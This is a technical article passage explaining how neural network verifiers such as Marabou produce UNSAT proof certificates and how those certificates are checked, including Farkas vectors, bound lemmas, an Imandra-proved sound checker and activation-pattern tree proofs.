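| Lower bound | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Upper bound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Row E3, for example, stands for f₁ − z₁ − aux₁ = 0.

### Farkas vectors

Farkas' lemma is a classical result about systems of linear constraints. In the form that Isac and colleagues use, it says that exactly one of two things is true. Either some V satisfies both the equations and the bounds, or there is a vector w, with one number for each equation, such that

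wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V within the bounds.

The product wᵀ·A·V is the sum of the equations' left-hand sides, each multiplied by its number in w. A solution V would make every left-hand side 0, so the sum would also be 0. If the sum is negative for every V within the bounds, there is no solution within them.

A checker's soundness depends only on this short argument. The converse, that a suitable w exists whenever the constraints have no solution, is harder to prove. It guarantees that there is always a vector for the verifier to put in the certificate.

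To test a vector, the checker computes the largest value the total can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If that value is below zero, the vector is a valid proof.

No vector can work for the |x| query as it stands, because its linear constraints have a solution: x = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 0, f₁ = f₂ = 1, aux₁ = aux₂ = 1 and y = 2. The network never behaves like this, since ReLU(0) is 0, but the matrix does not contain that fact. Marabou therefore has to split, and each half then has a Farkas vector:

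| First ReLU | New bounds | w | Total | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | z₁ ≤ 0, f₁ ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | f₁ + f₂ − y | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Active | z₁ ≥ 0, aux₁ ≤ 0 | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | aux₁ + aux₂ − y | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The inactive case uses only E5. Here f₁ is 0 and f₂ is at most 1, so their sum cannot reach 1.5. In the active case, subtracting E3 and E4 from E5 replaces each f with z + aux. Adding E1 and E2 then removes z₁ and z₂, because one is x and the other is −x. This leaves y = aux₁ + aux₂, where aux₁ is 0 in this branch.

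The multipliers can have either sign because the rows are equations, but the sign of the whole vector matters. Negating the vector for the inactive case gives y − f₁ − f₂, which can be as large as 2, so a checker using this convention would reject it. The opposite convention, which requires the smallest value to be above zero, would work just as well if both the verifier and the checker used it.

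(The need for a split depends on which linear constraints the query includes. For z between −1 and 1, every ReLU also satisfies f ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding this inequality for both ReLUs gives y ≤ 1 at once.)

### How simplex produces the vectors

Marabou solves its linear programs with simplex, a standard algorithm that rearranges the equations so that each variable in one group equals a weighted sum of the remaining variables. Simplex also keeps a trial value for every variable, and these values satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds. If a variable is below its lower bound, simplex searches that variable's equation for another variable it can change to raise the sum. If there is none, it stops and returns UNSAT.

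In the active branch of the example, simplex may reach the row y = aux₁ + aux₂. Since aux₁ is fixed at 0 and aux₂ is at its upper bound of 1, y cannot rise from 1 to 1.5. This row is enough to show the contradiction, so the certificate only has to record how to derive the row from the original equations.

Simplex creates new rows only by scaling and adding existing ones, so every row is a sum of multiples of the original rows. To recover the multipliers, Isac and colleagues give each original equation an extra variable that occurs nowhere else. Simplex scales and adds the coefficients of these variables along with the rest of each row, so their coefficients in any later row are the multipliers.

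Marabou also tightens bounds during the search. In the inactive branch, for example, f₁ ≤ 0 and f₂ ≤ 1 give y ≤ 1. A single run may include many thousands of such steps, and storing a proof of each would waste memory because many are not used in the final contradiction.

Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors for each variable v: L(v) for its current lower bound and U(v) for its current upper bound. Each shows how to derive that bound directly from the ground bounds, which are the ones in the query or introduced by a split. A ground bound needs no explanation, so its vector is zero. When Marabou uses a row v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … to tighten the upper bound of v, it updates the vector by the same rule as the bound:

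U(v) = sum of cⱼ·U(vⱼ) where cⱼ > 0, plus sum of cⱼ·L(vⱼ) where cⱼ < 0, plus r.

Here r contains the multipliers that combine the original equations into the row c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … − v = 0. The rule for lower bounds swaps U and L.

In the active branch, z₁ ≥ 0 is a ground bound. Marabou can use the row x = z₁, which is E1 multiplied by −1, to deduce x ≥ 0, and it then sets L(x) = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Next, the row z₂ = −x, which is E2, gives z₂ ≤ 0. Because x has the coefficient −1 in this row,

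U(z₂) = −L(x) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

With the new vector, the checker adds E1 and E2 to get z₂ = −z₁. The ground bound z₁ ≥ 0 then gives z₂ ≤ 0 in one step, without the intermediate bound on x.

If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the branch has no solution, and U(v) − L(v) is a Farkas vector that proves it. In the inactive branch, y gets the upper bound 1, with U(y) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Its lower bound of 1.5 is a ground bound, and L(y) is the zero vector. U(y) − L(y) is the vector in the table.

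With this method, memory use depends only on the number of variables and equations, not on the number of tightening steps. After a split, the existing vectors remain valid in both branches, because a split only narrows the ground bounds. An old vector may then prove a tighter bound than the one Marabou recorded.

### Bound lemmas

Some deductions depend on the shape of the ReLU and do not follow from the network's equations and bounds. In the active branch, for example, z₂ ≤ 0 means the second ReLU is inactive, so f₂ = 0. Without the query's condition y ≥ 1.5, the equations and bounds still allow x = 0 with f₂ = aux₂ = 1 and y = 1, so no Farkas vector can prove f₂ = 0 from them.

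Marabou records such a step as a bound lemma. The lemma contains the bound that caused it (here z₂ ≤ 0), the vector that proves this bound (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the rule used, and the new bound (f₂ ≤ 0). The new bound counts as a ground bound in that node and all its descendants. With f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 0, the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) now closes the active branch too, since f₁ + f₂ − y is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5. This branch therefore has two valid proofs, a longer vector without the lemma and a shorter one with it.

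The verifier and the checker have to agree on the permitted rules in advance. Isac and colleagues list five for ReLUs. Two of them follow from the linear constraints if the matrix contains the variable aux:

| Known bound | New bound | Do the linear constraints suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| z ≥ c, where c > 0 | f ≥ c | Yes, because f = z + aux and aux ≥ 0 |
| f ≤ c | z ≤ c | Yes, for the same reason |
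| f ≥ c, where c > 0 | z ≥ c | No |
| z ≤ c, where c > 0 | f ≤ c | No |
| z ≤ c, where c ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | No |

A programmer can easily overlook the conditions on c. Suppose a checker also accepted the step from f ≥ c to z ≥ c when c is 0. Every ReLU satisfies f ≥ 0, so the checker would accept that every ReLU is active. In the |x| network, both x and −x would have to be at least 0, which leaves only x = 0 and y = 0. The checker would then accept a proof that y never reaches 0.5, although y is 1 at x = 1.

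Lemmas can also make proof trees much smaller. Isac and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two ReLUs in a row, where z₂ = −2f₁ and the output is f₂. The query is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Their tree splits on both ReLUs and has three leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) handles the same equation with a single lemma at the root and no splits. Since f₁ is never negative, z₂ ≤ 0, so f₂ = 0 and the output cannot reach 0.25.

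### Checking the tree

The finished certificate is a proof tree with a case split at each inner node, a Farkas vector at each leaf, and lemmas wherever Marabou used them. If a split directly produces contradictory bounds on a variable, the leaf contains that variable instead of a Farkas vector.

The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the query. It then goes through the tree, confirming at each inner node that the two children are the active and inactive cases of one of the query's ReLUs, and applying the new bounds at each child. It checks every lemma against the list of rules. At each leaf, it multiplies the vector by the matrix and tests whether the largest possible total is negative. The checker does no searching, and it never divides, which helps limit rounding errors.

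The comparison at the root does not cover Marabou's preprocessing, because in the 2022 version proof production began only after that step. Before the search, the preprocessor simplifies the query, tightens bounds and, as Wu and colleagues describe, merges variables that it finds to be equal. Suppose the user wants to prove the false claim that y < 0.8 for the |x| network, and a bug in the preprocessor narrows the input interval to [−0.5, 0.5]. Marabou would answer UNSAT with a valid certificate, but the certificate would be for the narrower query.

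### The collision avoidance experiments

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and its certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total.

The checker rejected 77 leaves. In their conference slides, Isac and colleagues report that 99.99% of leaves were correct. But even one rejected leaf means that part of the input region is not covered, so a user needs to know how many complete certificates passed. Of the 113 certificates, 97 (86%) did. Most of the other 16 had very few rejected leaves. One had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients, which make rounding errors worse.

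They passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints that is much slower than Marabou on whole networks but more reliable in its arithmetic. cvc5 found all 77 UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each. All 113 of Marabou's answers were therefore right, including the 16 with faulty certificates.

The |x| network shows how a correct answer can have a faulty certificate. Suppose rounding changes the vector for the active branch from (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) to (1, 1, −1, −0.999, 1). Some terms no longer cancel, and the total becomes

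aux₁ + 0.999·aux₂ + 0.001·f₂ − 0.001·z₂ − y.

Its largest value is 0 + 0.999 + 0.001 + 0.001 − 1.5 = −0.499. This is still negative, so the altered vector is a valid proof despite the rounding. But if the query asked for y ≥ 1.0005, the exact vector would give −0.0005 and the altered one +0.0005. The checker would then reject the altered vector, although the answer is still UNSAT. Certificates can therefore tolerate rounding errors in the verifier as long as the property holds by a large enough margin.

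Solving a rejected leaf again with cvc5 is a practical repair, but for those 16 queries the user also has to trust cvc5, which is a large program. Isac and colleagues suggest using a solver that produces its own proofs and inserting those proofs into the tree.

Recording the certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries, though the time was not negligible. Isac and colleagues had not had time to add proof recording to all of Marabou's methods for computing bounds, so they switched off the ones that lacked it. The 5.7% does not include any speed lost by doing without those methods. The networks are also small by current standards, and Isac and colleagues left other benchmarks to future work. Even so, the experiments showed that a complete verifier could support its UNSAT answers on a safety-critical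 system with acceptable overhead. A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues still knew of no other verifier that produced such proofs.

The vectors may also shorten the search. A contradiction in one branch often depends on only a few of the splits above it, and a verifier that knows which ones can skip every other branch with the same splits. SAT solvers rely heavily on this technique. Isac and colleagues proposed it as future work, and *PICID* (2025) takes it up.

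### How large a certificate must be

The certificates in these experiments average about 13,000 leaves. Each query has roughly 300 equations, so an average certificate contains up to 4 million numbers, not counting the lemmas. This is large for a proof, but 13,000 leaves is far below the worst case for 300 ReLUs, 2³⁰⁰ leaves.

Deciding whether a query is UNSAT is coNP-complete, so no format can keep every certificate short unless NP equals coNP. A certificate is short if its length is at most some fixed power of the query's length. If every UNSAT query had a short certificate that a program could check in polynomial time, the problem would belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. Every other problem in coNP would then belong to NP too, because each can be translated efficiently into this one. Isac and colleagues point out that such certificates may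 not exist, and that finding them would settle a major open problem.

This limit concerns the worst case as queries grow without bound. Particular queries, or whole families of useful ones, may still have short certificates. The certificate for |x| needs only two leaves and ten numbers. The limit also doesn't show that any particular network with 300 ReLUs needs a huge certificate.

The limit also doesn't make checking slow compared with solving, because Marabou's certificate grows along with its search, and checking each leaf requires little more than multiplying a vector by a matrix. The certificate is usually manageable if Marabou can finish the search. When a query would need an extremely large proof tree, Marabou runs out of time before it produces a certificate.

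The limit applies to every format, so it gives no reason to prefer one. But on a given query, one format may need far fewer leaves than another. Both the inequality f ≤ (z + 1)/2 and the lemma for z₂ = −2f₁ removed the need to split. A richer set of rules can therefore shorten certificates, but someone has to prove that each added rule is sound.

### The program that checks

Isac and colleagues proposed trusting the checker's code because a programmer can read all of it. The checker has no correctness proof, and it also has two weaknesses that a careful reading may not reveal.

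Wu and colleagues describe the proof checker as a component of Marabou's own C++ program, which runs it automatically after an UNSAT answer. If Marabou misreads the network file, the checker works from the same wrong query.

The other is that it uses floating point, like the verifier whose rounding errors it is supposed to catch. At each leaf it adds up products of coefficients and bounds and tests whether the total is negative. A computer that keeps three significant digits and works from left to right calculates 100 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.2 as −0.2, while the exact result is 0.2. A checker with this arithmetic would accept the leaf as contradictory, although a solution may exist there. C++ programs usually keep about 16 digits, so the same mistake requires numbers that differ much more in size, but an attacker who designs the network can choose such weights, as Zombori and colleagues did to hide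 a backdoor from MIPVerify.

For ordinary networks, a false acceptance is unlikely. The checker uses the original equations at every leaf, so it avoids the errors that build up in Marabou's tableau over thousands of steps. It would accept a false UNSAT answer only if its own rounding also hid the error. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the checker more than the verifier, but it doesn't prove the checker sound. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) therefore began rewriting the checker in Imandra with exact arithmetic, aiming to prove it sound.

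## 2023–2025: a checker proved sound in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues chose Imandra partly because it can run the same code that it verifies. Its language is a subset of OCaml, a functional programming language. For exact arithmetic it uses Zarith, a library that keeps as many digits as a calculation needs, so 100 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.2 equals exactly 0.2.

### The prototype of 2023

The 2023 program read a Marabou certificate from a text file, rebuilt the proof tree and made the same checks as the C++ checker, including those on bound lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues had written the whole program but proved only some groundwork in linear algebra, for example that multiplying a vector by c multiplies its product with any other vector by c.

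They tried storing vectors as lists, which hold every entry in order, and as sparse vectors, which hold only the non-zero entries in a structure that is quick to search. Of the 40 entries in the matrix for the |x| network, 27 are zero, and larger networks usually have a higher proportion of zeros, so sparse vectors should save work. The table shows how many seconds each version took to check Marabou's certificates for five ACAS Xu queries. "Trusted" means that the program used the new bound in each lemma without checking it.

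| Network, property | C++ | Lists, lemmas trusted | Lists, lemmas checked | Sparse, lemmas trusted | Sparse, lemmas checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), 3 | 5 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| (2, 9), 4 | 6 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| (3, 7), 3 | 11 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| (5, 7), 3 | 3 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| (5, 9), 3 | 15 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

With lists, checking every lemma multiplied the time by about five, to about 150 times as long as C++, or up to 37 minutes for one query. Sparse vectors with unchecked lemmas were the fastest combination in Imandra, taking only two to three times as long as C++ on four of the five queries. But a program that doesn't check lemmas can accept a false proof. For example, a certificate for the |x| network could include f₁ ≤ 0 and f₂ ≤ 0 as lemmas without proof, and the program would accept that y is never above 0.

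Desmartin and colleagues nevertheless concentrated on lists, because Imandra already included proved facts about them. One drawback is that lists can differ in length. In the 2023 code, the function that computes the largest value of a row stopped when any of its lists ran out and returned the sum so far. If a certificate had too few bounds, the function would drop some terms, and a total that should be positive could come out negative. A soundness theorem for such code has to assume that the lengths match, and the program has to check that they do.

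By May 2024, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues had a "certified core", described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). They had proved eight patterns of bound lemma, each in isolation, but left the soundness of the whole checker to future work. The program took 106 seconds on average to check certificates for 90 queries about a robot controller. Desmartin and colleagues published the full soundness theorem on 22 September 2025, in a paper for the conference Interactive Theorem Proving.

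### How the finished checker works

The checker represents a proof tree as a data type that is either a leaf, which contains a Farkas vector, or a node, which contains a split and exactly two smaller trees. The type therefore rules out a certificate that omits one half of a split. The split may be on a ReLU, identified by the positions of its variables z, f and aux, or on a single variable, which is at most some number k in one half and at least k in the other.

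The main function, check_tree, takes the matrix A, the upper bounds u, the lower bounds l, the list C of ReLU constraints and the proof tree T. At each node, it first looks up the split in C. Without this step, a certificate could pair z₁ with f₂, which belong to different ReLUs in the |x| network. At x = −1, z₁ is −1 and f₂ is 1, so this input would fall in neither the "active" half, which requires z₁ ≥ 0, nor the "inactive" half, which requires f₂ ≤ 0.

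Next, the function update_bounds computes the bounds for the two halves. For a ReLU, it sets the upper bound of z and both bounds of f to 0 in the inactive half. In the active half, it sets the lower bound of z and both bounds of aux to 0. The function overwrites the old bounds without comparing them with the new ones. If an old bound was tighter, the checker loses information, which may make it reject a valid certificate but can't make it accept an invalid one.

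The checker then applies the same procedure to each half. At a leaf, the certificate supplies one multiplier for each equation, and the checker works out the multipliers for the bounds itself. It writes each bound as an expression that cannot be negative, so f₂ ≤ 1 becomes 1 − f₂ ≥ 0, and y ≥ 1.5 becomes y − 1.5 ≥ 0. It then adds as much of each expression as it needs to cancel all the variables. In the inactive branch of the |x| query, this gives

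(f₁ + f₂ − y) + (0 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + (y − 1.5) = −0.5.

At any solution, the first bracket is 0 because it is one of the query's equations, and the other three are at least 0. Their sum would therefore be at least 0, but it is −0.5, so there is no solution. The checker accepts a leaf when every variable cancels and the remaining constant is negative, and it accepts a tree when every split and leaf passes.

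### The theorem

In symbols, Desmartin and colleagues proved that

if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true, then there is no s such that A·s = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u, and f = ReLU(z) in s for every ReLU in C.

In words, if the checker accepts the tree, the query has no solution. This holds for every matrix, set of bounds and tree, so it covers queries of any size. The theorem makes no assumption about where the tree came from, so acceptance guarantees that the query is UNSAT even if Marabou has a bug or an attacker wrote the certificate by hand.

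The version that Imandra checked refers to a slightly larger function, valid_proof, which makes structural checks, for example on the dimensions of the matrix, before calling check_tree. It deals with the problem of mismatched lists.

### The proof

At the leaves, the proof needs only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers and a solution cannot both exist. Desmartin and colleagues split this into two statements, that an accepted combination is always negative and that the same combination is at least 0 at a solution. The argument just given for the inactive branch combines these two statements.

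Other researchers had already proved Farkas' lemma in theorem provers, including Rocq, but some of those proofs depend on large matrix libraries. Desmartin and colleagues instead state it for lists of linear expressions, which Imandra's automation handles more easily. With its supporting lemmas, this part of the proof is nearly 200 lines long.

They then had to show that the list of expressions means the same as the original matrix and bounds. Each row and each bound becomes one expression, so this is obvious on paper. In Imandra, the rows needed little guidance, but the bounds were harder because one function finds a bound by its position in the list, while another works through the list from the beginning. Imandra needs a separate proof that the two agree, even though a person can see it at once.

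The next part of the proof shows that splits lose no solutions. Suppose s is a solution of the query at a node. If the split is on a single variable, its value in s is either at most k or at least k. If the split is on a ReLU, either z is negative and f is 0, or z is at least 0 and aux is 0. The proof then checks each position in the vector. In the inactive case, z is within its new bounds because it is negative, f because it is 0, and every other variable because its bounds haven't changed. The active case works the same way. So s is also a solution of one of the two halves.

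In the lemma about ReLU splits, the published paper mistakenly gives z an upper bound of 0 in the active half, where it should give a lower bound. With that bound, the input x = 0.5 of the |x| network, where z₁ is 0.5, would belong to neither half, and the lemma would be false. The code and the printed proof of the lemma both have the correct bounds. In a talk at the conference in October 2025, Desmartin and colleagues showed the Imandra statement of the lemma, which takes its bounds directly from the code. The misprint therefore doesn't affect the theorem, and a machine-checked version could not have contained it.

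The rest of the proof is by induction on the tree. If the tree is a single leaf, the theorem follows from Farkas' lemma. Otherwise, suppose the theorem holds for the two subtrees. If the checker accepts the whole tree, it has accepted both subtrees, so neither half of the split query has a solution. Any solution of the query would also solve one of the halves, so the query has none. Imandra derives this induction scheme automatically from the definition of the function, but the user has to supply other facts, such as that the lists keep matching lengths after each split.

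### 456 certificates

The theorem would also hold for a checker that rejected every certificate, so only experiments can show whether this one is useful. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two sets of queries that Marabou solves quickly. One set concerns a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other concerns a controller that steers a robot. They left out certificates of 5 MB or more. The times in the table are averages.

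| | Collision avoidance | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates that Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates tested | 276 | 180 |
| Certificates accepted | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's time to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker's time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker's time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues found that checking in Imandra took 4.56 times as long as solving the query on the first set and 4.76 times as long on the second. Certificates are appealing partly because checking is normally much faster than solving. Imandra was also slower than the C++ checker, taking roughly 8,000 times as long on the first set and 900 times as long on the second. Even so, all 456 checks together took a little over three hours, which someone certifying a single controller could easily accept.

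They attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and lists, and suggest that maps, a structure like the sparse vectors of 2023, could make checking much faster. They also suggest that Imandra's time may grow in proportion to Marabou's regardless of network size, but say this needs further study. The averages are weak evidence for it because Marabou's two averages are almost equal, so they can't show how Imandra's time changes with Marabou's. The C++ checker took ten times as long on the robotics certificates as on the others, while Imandra took only 8% longer. A large fixed amount of time spent on each certificate would produce the same pattern.

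The 2023 plan was to look for certificates on which the C++ checker fails because of rounding but the exact checker succeeds. The 2025 experiments produced none, because both checkers accepted every certificate. In 2022, however, the C++ checker had rejected parts of 16 of the 113 ACAS Xu certificates. The ACAS Xu networks are larger, and the 2025 tests left out the biggest certificates, so the full acceptance in 2025 may partly reflect easier tests. For these 456 queries, the new checker guarantees that its acceptances are right, but it did not correct any earlier verdict.

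### The missing lemmas

Desmartin and colleagues switched off Marabou's use of bound lemmas to obtain certificates that the theorem covers. They had implemented lemma checking in Imandra but had not proved it sound. The published checker code reads the list of lemmas at each node but does not use it.

Ignoring lemmas is safe, but it makes the checker reject certificates that depend on them. In the active branch of the |x| query, the short vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) depends on the lemma f₂ ≤ 0. Without the lemma, f₁ + f₂ − y could be as large as 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the checker rejects the leaf. The longer vector (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) passes without the lemma, but in general Marabou has to replace lemmas with more splits.

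That can make a proof larger. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits. Desmartin and colleagues call the lemmas key to solving larger queries. In the 2023 experiments, lemmas accounted for most of the certificate size and most of the checking time. The theorem therefore does not cover most of the content of an ordinary Marabou certificate for a network like those of ACAS Xu.

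The missing argument is short when written informally. If s is a solution at some node, it must satisfy the bound that the lemma's own vector proves, such as z₂ ≤ 0. Then f₂ = ReLU(z₂) = 0 in s, so s still satisfies the bounds after the checker adds f₂ ≤ 0. The lemma therefore removes no solutions, and the induction works as it does for a split. The 2024 preprint already contained proofs of the individual patterns. The remaining task is to prove that the code applies each pattern under the right conditions, calculates the first bound correctly and uses the new bound only in that node and the nodes below it.

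Even with such a proof, a sound checker that uses exact arithmetic could reject a bound that Marabou recorded. Suppose Marabou recorded z₂ ≤ 0, but its rounded vector proves only z₂ ≤ 10⁻¹⁷. The rule that gives f₂ ≤ 0 then doesn't apply. The checker could instead use the rule for positive bounds, which gives f₂ ≤ 10⁻¹⁷ and would usually be enough to close the leaf. A useful checker would need to make such adjustments, and each would need a proof.

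### Where the theorem starts

The theorem concerns the query (A, u, l, C) and does not guarantee that Marabou built this query correctly from the network and the property.

The user specifies bounds only for the query's inputs and outputs. Desmartin and colleagues describe computing the bounds for all the hidden units by passing the input bounds forward through the network, and the theorem takes the results as given. Suppose a mistake in this step gave f₁ and f₂ an upper bound of 0.3 each in the |x| network. Then f₁ + f₂ could be at most 0.6, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that the query with y ≥ 0.8 has no solution. But the property y < 0.8 is false, since y is 1 at x = 1. The pooling mistake that made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT give false answers was an error in this kind of calculation. If Marabou made a similar mistake while setting up a query, the verified checker would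 not detect it.

A checker could remove this particular risk by recalculating the first bounds from the matrix and the input bounds, using exact arithmetic and a calculation proved correct. This would be a smaller extension than formalizing network files.

Marabou sometimes finds during preprocessing that a query is UNSAT. In the 2025 experiments it wrote no proof in those cases, so the user has to trust the preprocessor.

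The checker also depends on software outside the theorem. A parser turns Marabou's file into the data type, and the theorem applies to the parser's output. If the program that writes the file rounds a weight to a few digits, the checker does exact arithmetic on the wrong weight. The user also has to trust Imandra's prover, which accepted the proof, and Zarith, which does the arithmetic.

Imandra has a logic mode, in which people prove theorems, and a program mode, in which code executes. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Imarabou*, the notes that accompany the code, that checking a particular certificate does not currently work in logic mode. They consider this unimportant because logic mode is meant for reasoning about the algorithm in general. Users run the checker either in program mode or as OCaml code that Imandra extracts and a standard compiler translates. When the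 checker accepts a certificate, the result is therefore the output of a program whose algorithm was proved sound, and Imandra does not record a theorem that this particular query is UNSAT. The proof in Imandra covers only the source code, whereas the proof of CakePB, one of the verified checkers in the 2026 SAT Competition, extends to the compiled program and the file it reads.

These trusted parts carry different amounts of risk. Many people use the OCaml compiler and Zarith for other purposes, so a serious error in either is likely to be found. Marabou's code for building queries has far fewer users and changes as its developers add features. It is also the part where a single mistake is most likely to cause a false UNSAT answer while leaving the certificate valid.

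### "Full proof of certificate correctness"

Desmartin and colleagues say in their abstract that Imandra lets them obtain "full proof of certificate correctness". This is accurate for a certificate without bound lemmas, if "correct" means that the constraints at the root of its tree have no solution. For that result the proof is complete, covering every leaf, both kinds of split and the algorithm's exact arithmetic.

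Readers could easily take the phrase to mean more than it does. Later in the paper, Desmartin and colleagues describe the result more precisely, as a guarantee about the constraints at the root. It doesn't cover the certificates that Marabou writes with its usual optimisations, and it doesn't establish that the network has the property. They list both the soundness of the lemmas and the step from the network to the query as future work, and they give the same limits in their conference slides.

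Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, calls the program the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. She is one of its developers, but the claim is plausible, since Marabou was the only verifier known to produce such proofs when the work began. A verified checker therefore exists, but the 2025 version handles only a restricted form of certificate from one verifier, for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs. Extending it to other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several inputs, should be fairly easy. Smooth functions are harder, because Marabou does not produce proofs for the approximations it uses with them.

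### How much work is a proof?

The theorem was published more than two years after the 2023 plan, although the underlying mathematics fits on a page. Much of the effort went into details a mathematician would skip, such as lists of equal length and two functions that look up the same bound in different ways. Imandra's automation reduced the amount people had to write, generating proof steps much longer than their instructions. Desmartin and colleagues say their work could in principle be repeated in Isabelle, Lean, Rocq and other theorem provers, but in their experience Imandra's automation and fast execution make it an ideal choice.

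To make the proof easier, Desmartin and colleagues used lists in the program and accepted that the checker would be slower. They also saved work by leaving the lemmas for later, which restricted the theorem to certificates that Marabou produces with an important feature switched off.

By the end of 2026, labour is a much weaker explanation for such gaps. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude, runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A soundness proof for a few rules about ReLUs is tiny by comparison. Current AI systems could probably prove the lemmas sound, or prove that a faster checker with sparse vectors gives the same answers as the one with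 lists. This is an inference from results in mathematics. No published attempt on this checker has confirmed it, and experience with Lean may not carry over fully to Imandra, which has a smaller community.

Even if proofs became easy to produce, someone would still have to choose the right theorem, because a machine can also check a proof of the wrong one. If the theorem assumes that the hidden bounds are correct, automated proving will not reveal errors in them. A theorem that starts from the network file also requires an agreed definition of what the file means, which depends partly on the people who maintain the format. Teams also need a reason to do the work, and VNN-COMP gives no points for certificates, so spending a month on a verified checker instead of on speed does not help a team in the competition.

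Someone may already have filled the gap, perhaps in a thesis or a code repository, but no published proof of the bound lemmas for this checker is well known, nor is any port of it to another theorem prover. In *TorchLean* (February 2026), outside solvers similarly produce data for Lean to check, but much of that checking concerns bound propagation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which appeared two months after the Imandra theorem, still relies on lemmas and gives an example in which two of them replace every split. The Imandra theorem does not yet cover that one-node proof, although it covers a longer proof of the same result that uses splits.

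## 2025: certificates from other branch-and-bound verifiers, and smaller certificates

Marabou rules out branches with linear programming, which supplies the Farkas vectors for its certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely mainly on bound propagation and have no such vectors to record. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a certificate that these verifiers can also produce. It records how the verifier split the problem but not why each branch is contradictory, so the checker has to prove that itself.

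### A certificate made of case splits

When a verifier closes a branch, it has assumed that certain ReLUs are active and certain others inactive. Duong and colleagues call such a set of assumptions an activation pattern, and they call their format activation pattern tree proofs (APTP). For the |x| network and the query y ≥ 1.5, a certificate looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
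(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0))))
```

The last assertion lists the two leaves. N_1 is the weighted sum that enters the first ReLU, negative in one leaf and at least 0 in the other.

The verifier only has to record the current pattern each time it closes a branch, which adds very little overhead. Duong and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The format is designed for splits on ReLUs, so it does not suit every search. They left the ACAS Xu networks out of their tests because verifiers can solve those without splitting on ReLUs.

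The certificate contains no weights, so the checker reads them from the ONNX file and builds the constraints itself, whereas Marabou's checker starts from constraints that Marabou built. A verifier's mistake in reading the network therefore doesn't carry over to the check, although the checker can make its own mistakes.

### Solving every leaf again

The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the leaves form a tree in which every split has both an active and an inactive branch. It then writes the network, the input region and the negated property as a mixed integer linear program. For each leaf, it adds the leaf's assumptions and runs Gurobi to check whether the constraints have a solution. The checker returns "uncertified" if Gurobi finds a solution for any leaf, and "certified" otherwise.

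A leaf usually fixes only some of the ReLUs. Each of the others has a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and these constraints:

f ≥ z, f ≥ 0, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on z. If a = 0, the constraints force f = 0 and z ≤ 0. If a = 1, they force f = z and z ≥ 0. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the constraints describe a ReLU exactly if both bounds are valid.

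A value of u that is too small would exclude real inputs, and the checker could then certify a false property, as with the hidden bounds in Marabou's queries. APTPchecker calculates these bounds itself, so that calculation has to be trusted.

A leaf is a simple linear program only if it determines the state of every ReLU. Duong and colleagues describe each leaf as a simple linear program in their argument for correctness, but in their experiments a leaf problem from NeuralSAT left 601 ReLUs undecided on average, and one from α,β-CROWN left 414. Gurobi then has to run its own branch and bound inside the leaf.

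A valid certificate can contain very little evidence. The tree for |x| could be a single leaf with no assumptions, and the checker would certify it after solving the whole query itself. The same is true of any property that holds. The more splits the verifier records, the less the checker has to search.

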